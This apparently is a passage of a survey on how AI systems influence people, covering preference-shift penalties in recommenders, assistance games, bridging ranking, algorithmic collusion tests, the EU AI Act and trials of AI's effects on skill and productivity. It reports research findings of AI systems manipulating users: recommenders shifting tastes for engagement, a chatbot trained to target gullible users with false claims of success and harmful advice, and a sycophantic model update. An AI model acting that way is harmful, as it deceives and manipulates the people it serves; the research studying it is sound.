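Another approach penalises changes to people's preferences, whether or not the system gains from them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a model on logs of what a service offered people and what they chose. The model infers people's preferences and predicts how a new recommender would change them. Engineers can then compare these changes with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust.

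The researchers used two such standards. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences that the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call "natural" shifts. They then trained a recommender to maximise

engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

All three terms score the same chosen items. If a service teaches a viewer to like angry clips, the first term may be high, but the other two will be low because she would not have enjoyed those clips if the service had not changed her tastes.

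The table gives average totals for simulated users over a series of recommendations:

| How the items score | Trained for the next choice | Trained for the long term | Long term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-term training produced the most engagement, but the recommender showed items that users would have disliked under their original preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might consider a lot. The sum rose sharply, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it, so the increase cannot show that users were better off.

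In these runs the recommender trained directly on the simulated users. A real company could not safely let an untested recommender experiment on its users, so the researchers also trained one on their learned model of users, and its sum was nearly as high, at 15.52. But they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing people, and their method assumes that engineers know how preferences lead to choices.

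### Choosing the baseline

Both methods compare people with how they would have been otherwise, and the result depends heavily on what "otherwise" means. Farquhar and colleagues suggest defining it by simulating a trusted default system, applying a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freezing preferences as they are now. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see and absorb all the available content, but they settled for the random recommender because it at least has no objective.

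Suppose politics makes up 20% of a viewer's choices in January and 45% in November with the recommender. It is an election year and her friends talk mostly about politics, so by November the share would also have risen to 25% with random recommendations and to 40% with no video service. The recommender's influence is then 25 percentage points measured against January, 20 against random recommendations, or 5 against no video service.

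A baseline can also protect preferences that people would be better off without. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health campaigns treat changing a preference for smoking as legitimate, because addiction and misinformation help to create it. If a health app loses reward whenever its users depart from their initial preferences, that penalty discourages it from trying to change smokers' preference for smoking.

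### Learning what a person wants

In an assistance game, the system does not know what the person wants and has to find out while helping. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot. In each round both observe the state of the world, s, the human takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R. Both then receive the same reward:

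R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ represents what the human wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. Because the robot's reward depends on what she wants and not on her approval, it gains nothing by deceiving her, and it has a reason to ask when it is unsure.

An example from the paper shows how much asking can be worth. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average results are:

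| What the robot knows | Best choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about θ | 50 of each | 50 |
| Which item the human prefers | 90 of that item | 67.5 |
| The exact value of θ | 90 of the preferred item, or 50 of each if θ is near one half | 67.8 |

One question about which item she prefers raises the average reward by 17.5, so the robot should ask unless the burden on her of answering outweighs that gain.

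The human also has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.52 and she can make two items while the robot watches. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two paperclips, the robot infers that she prefers them and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each to signal that she is nearly indifferent, and the robot understands the signal, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a person who acts as though the robot were not there does not produce the best joint result.

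### From toy problems to Minecraft

For a long time, only tiny assistance games could be solved, because the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the human already knows her own goal, θ. It also relaxed the assumption that she acts perfectly rationally.

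In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger game, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. The house has more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

Standard reinforcement learning did poorly. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the human's next moves and the likely rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The researchers tested both methods on new houses with a simulated builder:

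| | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best version of standard reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the human removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions the players needed. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation.

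This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But success at building a house is easy to measure, because software can count the correct blocks during training. Nobody has a similar way to measure how well a chatbot's advice about a divorce matched what the person wanted.

The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot infers from a human's action depends on what the human would have done if they had different goals. In the study by Cen and colleagues, some listeners ignored songs they enjoyed. An assistant that took every ignored song as a sign of dislike would learn the wrong preferences for these listeners.

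### When wants change

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. This is reasonable for one building session, but an assistant may serve someone for years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system closely fitted to its users' past preferences will suit them less and less as they and their society change.

In their comparison of eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. An assistant that treats her preferences, θ, as fixed would take the second request as new evidence about what she wanted all along. It cannot represent the possibility that her preferences changed, or that its own reassurances about her health helped change them.

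*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from changes it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. Suppose a booking assistant's records show that a traveller flew on all eight of her trips last year and took the train on both of her trips this year. If she has decided to stop flying, the assistant should give the recent trips more weight. If she took the train because a strike had closed the airport, the assistant should keep booking flights. The records are the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to ask her why she switched.

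### Better signals of what people value

A service can keep its training method and replace clicks with a better signal. The simplest way is to ask people what they want, as YouTube does with its star ratings. But Smitha Milli and colleagues found that ranking Twitter posts by stated preferences could favour posts that agreed with users' existing views.

Another option is to collect feedback after users have seen the outcome. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, a rating collected after the departure date would have removed the reward for false claims of success. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by simulating what happens after someone follows a chatbot's advice and collecting feedback on the simulated result. In its study with real users, models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate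 feedback.

Hindsight helps when events expose the mistake, but not when the system has changed the standard by which people judge the past. For example, someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be glad to have heard about it. In Carroll and colleagues' comparison, this is the weakness of final reward.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking looks for approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, which X uses to attach corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. The scoring model assumes that

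rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to label raters as left-wing or right-wing. If two groups regularly disagree, the model gives them viewpoint scores with opposite signs. It also penalises large helpfulness scores more heavily than large viewpoint scores, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. In X's published algorithm, the basic threshold for showing a note is a helpfulness score of 0.40.

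Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. The overall average is 0.4, and all the raters are equally lenient. Leaving out the penalties, two notes would score as follows:

| | Approval among the 90 | Approval among the 10 | Simple average | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.10 |
| Bridging note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.40 |

A majority vote would rank the partisan note first. The bridging model attributes most of that note's approval to raters' viewpoints, so only the other note appears.

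Agreement across a divide does not prove that a note is accurate, because both groups may share a false belief. An accurate note on a highly disputed subject may also never win enough approval from one of the groups. People can manipulate the system by rating like one group for months and then approving a note that favours the other. In a field trial by Stray and colleagues that ranked whole feeds, rankings that favoured bridging content had small effects at most.

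### Preserving people's choices

A system that cannot tell what someone wants can still try to keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran include this among their conditions for acceptable influence. Researchers measure it with "empowerment", which is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world. When each action has a certain result, this is

empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the person can bring about)

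A viewer who can reach eight kinds of video through her choices has an empowerment of 3 bits. If the feed shows her the same thing whatever she clicks, her empowerment is 0. A system can increase empowerment without guessing which video she wants. But eight kinds of junk score as high as eight kinds she values, and an app that blocks gambling sites would lower her score even if she had asked for the block.

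User controls give people a more direct way to choose. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much effort people need to steer a feed that maximises engagement. In the model, a person decides deliberately whether to open an item, but how long they stay depends on impulse. Someone at work may want calm music but listen longer to a favourite singer who distracts them. If they listen to the singer for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 20, the service will keep playing the singer unless they refuse those songs more than a third of the time.

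Refusing a session leaves the listener worse off now but can leave them better off later. Suppose a session with the singer is worth 2 to a listener, a session of calm music is worth 5, and the service switches to calm music after three refusals. The listener loses 6 by refusing three times and then gains 3 per session, so refusing benefits only someone who plans at least six sessions ahead. Now suppose the service adds a "not for me" button that it takes as seriously as a refusal, and that pressing it reduces a session's value to the listener by 0.5. The listener can press it and still enjoy the music, so three presses lose only 1.5 and the listener comes out ahead by the fourth session.

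Shirali proves that such a critical horizon exists and that people who plan less far ahead than this end up advancing the service's objective. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can shorten the horizon considerably. The result is theoretical and assumes that the service interprets people's behaviour correctly and responds in the way that best serves its own objective, whereas a real service could ignore the button.

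### When helping one user harms others

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a language model should adapt to each user, because a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences suits hardly anyone well. If 60% of the people whose ratings are used in training prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea would combine personal models with safety limits that apply to all users. These limits can block dangerous requests but do not resolve conflicts between users with ordinary aims.

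Suppose an assistant tries to maximise its user's empowerment, and a tennis court has four free slots on Saturday. Booking all four gives her four options, or 2 bits of empowerment, until she decides when to play, but leaves no slots for her neighbours.

Navigation apps can make everyone worse off, including their own users. In Braess's paradox, a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel to the same town by one of two routes. Each route has a motorway that always takes 45 minutes and a bridge that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a short link road opens that lets drivers use both bridges and skip both motorways. The first driver to try it needs 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so an app that serves its own user will recommend it. When every app does the same, all 4,000 drivers cross both bridges, and the trip takes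 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either original route would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

If the drivers split evenly between the two old routes again, the trip would take 65 minutes, so an app meant to benefit all the drivers would keep most of them off the link road. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) simulates drivers who learn which routes are fast and a recommender that steers their learning towards a better result for the group. The recommender could steer drivers more when it had more distinct recommendations to give. The method relies on knowing how drivers learn, which a real recommender could only approximate, according to the paper.

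The paper calls its task the "Learning Dynamic Manipulation Problem", which is fair. When half the drivers take each old route, any one of them could save 25 minutes by taking the link road, so a recommender that maintains the even split has to keep drivers from learning about this shortcut or from using it. A city could get the same 65-minute travel time by closing the link road, without misleading anyone.

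### Commitments and mediators

Systems that serve different users can also cooperate by making binding commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on learning algorithms, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Suppose each player can delegate the decision to a mediator, a program with published rules. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating scores −1, while staying out scores −2 at best. If the other player stays out and defects, delegating loses nothing, because it scores −2, the same as defecting without the mediator.

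Training agents on everyone's total reward left them open to exploitation in the coin-splitting experiments by Piche and colleagues. Mediators avoid this weakness, but the players have to trust the mediating program to follow its rules, and their cooperation may hurt people outside the game. For example, a mediator that set the monopoly price for two competing shops would create a cartel, so the welfare it maximises has to include that of the shops' customers.

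### Testing for non-collusive pricing

A regulator could instead require each seller's software to show that it is competing. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test of this kind based on regret, which measures how much more a seller could have earned by pricing differently. In its simplest form,

regret = profit from the best single price in hindsight − actual profit

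In the earlier example with two sellers, each has a regret of 312 per period if both charge the monopoly price of 50, because either could have earned that much more by charging 37.5. If both charge the competitive price of 33.3, the regret is 0, because neither could have earned more by changing only its own price. Persistently high regret suggests that a seller is giving up profit to keep prices high.

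An auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the software has to try some of those prices and keep the records. The auditor does not have to find an agreement or, as the collusion index requires, know what a monopolist would earn. The test also catches sellers that charge 50 because they have misjudged demand, which protects customers but penalises an honest mistake.

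### The legal minimum

Most of these goals are voluntary, but some laws already limit how systems may influence people. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

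The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems but did not suspend this ban.

The conditions exclude much of the influence seen in the experiments. A feed that makes millions of people slightly more hostile may not significantly harm any of them. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that targeted gullible simulated users, but gullibility is not among the weaknesses the act lists. The chatbot's harmful advice could still fall under the general ban, but a court would have to decide whether a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative if it emerged from training without any instruction from the developer.

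China's rules for AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. The draft rules, which China's internet regulator published in December 2025, prohibited providers from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. The draft also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

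## What evidence would show that an interaction is beneficial

Only evidence about the people a system is meant to help can show whether it does what its developers intended for them. To test for benefit as defined in the opening section, an evaluator has to choose an alternative to compare the system with, an outcome other than the system's own objective, the people to count, a time span, and a way to treat gains and losses that fall on different people.

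### How each choice can reverse the verdict

Suppose a school gives 100 pupils a chatbot for their mathematics homework. The developer trained it to earn high ratings from pupils. Ratings would therefore be a poor test, and so would homework marks, because the chatbot can raise both by handing over answers. The evaluator uses an exam that pupils take without the chatbot. At the end of term they average 64 points, while similar pupils who did their homework alone average 60. Each row after the first changes one part of this comparison:

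| | With the chatbot | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 64 | 60 | +4 |
| Comparator: a booklet of worked examples | 64 | 66 | −2 |
| Outcome: share who choose mathematics next year | 30% | 35% | −5 |
| People: all 200 pupils in the year group | 59.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| Time span: an exam one year later | 57 | 59 | −2 |
| Spread: the weakest 25 users | 37 | 45 | −8 |

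The average chatbot user gains 4 points. The weakest 25 users lose 8 points because they copy answers, while the other 75 gain 8. The average of the 100 pupils without the chatbot falls from 60 to 55 because teachers stop going over homework in class, so the year group as a whole does worse.

All six results can be true at once. Two options for each of the five choices give 32 possible tests, and a developer who chose among them after seeing the data could probably find a favourable result. Evaluators therefore need to publish their choices in advance. They cannot use statistics to settle whether a gain for 75 pupils justifies a loss for 25, or whose values should count when a system changes what people value.

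### Perceived and measured gains

User reports are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be unreliable. In the flattery experiments, people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. People can also misjudge something as simple as how much time a tool saves them.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers completed 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed real tasks in advance, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Fixing the tasks first prevented a common error. Programmers with AI may write longer code or split their work into more pieces, which looks like higher output even if they achieve nothing extra. The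 trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), a laboratory study, found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote a web server 55.8% faster than those without one. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of what the model saw in training. Both results may be correct for the tasks and people studied, but neither shows the effect of AI on programming in general.

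METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported these estimates, in which a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Programmers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, from the original group (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

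METR considers the new figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more programmers to decline.

For example, suppose a programmer has six tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts her total from 32 hours to 14, a saving of 56%. If she withholds the long task because she fears having to do it without AI, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding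 back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

AI may well have begun to save these programmers time by late 2025, but the second trial is weak evidence of how much. It also does not change the earlier finding that people who had just spent hours using a tool were wrong about whether it had saved them time.

Even accurate reports of speed can overstate benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also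 examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and judged that both were exaggerating.

Finished products are a more independent outcome than speed or lines of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined data on more than 100,000 programmers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the study found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

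AI programming tools can make more work for the colleagues of the people who use them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on these tools, cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 programmers. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per programmer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. The figures are a vendor's and do not come from a randomised comparison. Still, an evaluator who measured only the programmers' own output would miss any effects on the people who review the code and the people who use it.

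### Help now and skill later

In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, a chatbot improved students' practice but harmed their learning. The researchers divided nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey into three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and the third with only traditional materials such as textbooks.

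| Compared with students who had no chatbot | Practice problems solved | Exam without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | little different |

The exam shows that the ordinary chatbot did harm. The hints avoided most of this harm, but the exam does not show that they produced anything like a 127% gain in skill. Both versions would have looked very successful if the evaluators had measured only the practice sessions.

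*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in adults. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some of them had access to GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

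The gap arose partly because the first experiment excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. It dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. This left 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without. A second experiment screened people with a short test before any of them had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

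How people used the AI also seemed to matter in the second experiment:

| Group | Problems solved after removal | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI mainly for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 89% | 7% |

The four groups did about equally well on the initial test. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. Participants also had little reason to persist, because payment did not depend on correct answers. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so it cannot show the effects of months of use.

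Skills matter at work too, especially when people have to check what an AI system produces. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial by researchers at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial, gives average quiz scores of 50% for those who had AI help and 67% for those who did not, a gap of 17 percentage points that many accounts report as "17% lower". Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to InfoQ (2026), programmers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. These subgroups were small, and people were not randomly assigned to them.

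Other trials have found gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only ChatGPT's hints produced significantly more learning than no hints, although the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment does not show whether the gains lasted. *Learning Not Cheating*, a 2025 preprint by Benjamin Lira and colleagues, reported that people who had practised writing cover letters with an AI tool still wrote better letters without it a day later than people who had practised alone. In the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the reduction in belief lasted at least two months. So AI help does not always weaken people's own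 abilities, but the evidence for lasting gains covers only days or months.

### Whether a loss of skill lasts

Some of the best evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find an adenoma, a growth that may become cancer.

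*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without the software. The comparison was not randomised, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and in use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect the result considerably.

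In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with such software. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
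|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the software was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse after removal than before, but the inexperienced doctors' result was also consistent with a fall from 31.9% to roughly 27% or a rise to roughly 39%.

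The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may therefore be temporary. A clinic that uses the software every day would still have a problem whenever it broke down.

A loss of unaided skill could also lower the baseline that other trials use for comparison. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with software and 36.7% without. If some doctors in the unaided examinations had become less attentive because they used the software at other times, part of the 8-point gap would reflect harm from the software rather than benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody has shown that it happened.

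Finding more growths is itself a proxy for preventing cancer. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the detection software because the evidence about its effect on cancer cases and deaths was very uncertain. The 2026 review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures and anxiety for patients without preventing any cancer.

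### Better than a person, or better than either alone

When people work with software, their joint performance can be compared with that of the person alone or the software alone. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly, the software 90%, and the two together 86%. Together they do better than the doctor alone but worse than the software alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination tended to outperform both, perhaps because such people could tell when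 to ignore the AI.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested much weaker systems than today's. In the newer Norwegian trial, only inexperienced doctors gained, which suggests that the benefit depends on the person's skill. The trial could not test the software alone because a doctor has to carry out the examination. Where software can do the whole job, researchers who leave out this comparison may credit a team of person and software with a gain that comes entirely from the software.

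### Treating one person and treating everyone

Most trials compare people who have a system with people who do not, and assume that neither group affects the other. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another's outcome. With interference, a trial can show an average benefit to individuals even if giving everyone the system would make the population worse off, or the reverse.

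The road network from the previous section shows how. Without the link road, all 4,000 drivers take 65 minutes. Suppose a company gives 200 of them an app that sends them over the link and both bridges, while the other 3,800 split evenly between the old routes. Each bridge now carries 2,100 cars and takes 21 minutes. Let Y(own, others) be a driver's travel time, given whether she and the other drivers have the app:

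effect in the trial = Y(app, few) − Y(no app, few) = 42 − 66 = −24 minutes

effect of full release = Y(app, all) − Y(no app, none) = 80 − 65 = +15 minutes

The trial shows a saving of 24 minutes, but releasing the app to everyone adds 15 minutes to each driver's travel time. A larger sample of drivers from the same town would not fix the error. Drivers without the app are the wrong comparison group because they share the roads with drivers who have it, so the app affects their travel times too.

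Cluster randomisation reduces this problem by assigning whole groups, such as towns, schools or circles of friends. If every driver in some towns has the app and nobody in the others does, the comparison is 80 minutes against 65. It works only to the extent that the groups are separate, so commuters between towns would blur the difference.

It also needs more people, because members of a group resemble one another. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between members' outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of

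1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 100 towns with 200 people each and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 5, so the 20,000 participants provide about as much information as 4,000 unrelated people.

Interference can also affect how people value a service. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the offer was for other students at their university to deactivate too, users were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. By economists' usual reasoning, the first two amounts alone would show that users benefit.

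These answers are consistent because someone may dislike a platform but dislike being the only one of her friends without it even more. A company that measured benefit by how reluctant each user is to leave would count this fear of being left out as value. The measured value can switch between positive and negative depending on whether users are asked about leaving alone or about everyone leaving together. The figures come from students and a four-week break, so they do not show what all users would pay for a permanent change.

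### Sample sizes for rare harms

A small trial can show an average benefit and miss a rare but serious harm entirely. If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n conversations without any harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

p ≤ 3 / n

An evaluator needs about 18,000 conversations without a single case to rule out a rate of 1 in 6,000. That rate is a realistic target, since about 1 in 5,600 of the Claude conversations studied by Sharma and colleagues showed signs that users had acted against their own values.

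Evaluators usually need more than 18,000 conversations. If their method detects only half the cases of harm, they need 36,000. Repeated conversations with the same few users count for less because they are not independent. And if the harm affects only a vulnerable 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, only about 360 of the 18,000 conversations will be with those users. Finding no harm in those 360 would not rule out a rate of 1 in 120 among vulnerable users.

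Comparing how often two versions cause a harm takes far more data than ruling out a given rate of harm in one version. An evaluator needs about 141,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new version doubles the rate of a harm from 1 in 6,000 conversations to 2 in 6,000. None of the chatbot trials in this or earlier sections had close to that many conversations, so the absence of a rare harm from their results is almost no evidence about its rate.

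### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single method meets all these requirements. A staged release gives a system to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. A long-run holdout group goes without a new feature for months or years after other users get it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether a mechanism can cause an effect under stated assumptions | How real people respond |
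| Laboratory study | Cause and effect over a short time, on outcomes a company may not record | Lasting effects, everyday use and rare harms |
| Staged release | Common effects in real use, before most people are exposed | Slow effects and effects of full release |
| Long-run holdout group | Effects that build up over time | Effects that other people's use has on the holdout group |
| Outside access to data | Whether a company's claims hold for other outcomes and groups | Causes, unless the data record random assignment |

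Simulations are most useful when researchers later check them against real use. Dean and colleagues argue that mathematical models of users could help monitor deployed systems as well as predict their effects. But when they reviewed models of recommenders, they found that most research focused on anticipating and controlling effects on society, and less on monitoring them.

A staged release reveals only the problems that its operators measure, which is why OpenAI's small test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not reveal the sycophancy. Holdout groups are most informative when their members have never had the feature, because removing it from existing users may not reverse its effects, as in the X feed experiment.

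Outside researchers can choose to measure outcomes that a company would rather not examine. They would benefit most from a record of which version each user was randomly assigned, because they could use it to estimate effects on new outcomes without running another trial.

### Cost, privacy and delay

Good trials are expensive. At $150 an hour, the 246 two-hour tasks in METR's first trial cost about $74,000 in programmers' time alone, and the resulting estimate still ranged from 2% to 39%. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same work without AI will take comparatively more effort. Large companies already run A/B tests, so their extra costs would come mainly from using better outcome measures and following people for longer.

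Privacy is a harder problem, because studying rare harms requires many conversations, including some of the most personal ones. A company could run outsiders' analysis on its own computers and release only the totals, but the outsiders could not check whether the software had misread a conversation unless some users agreed to share theirs. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone ashamed of what a chatbot led them to do seems especially likely to refuse.

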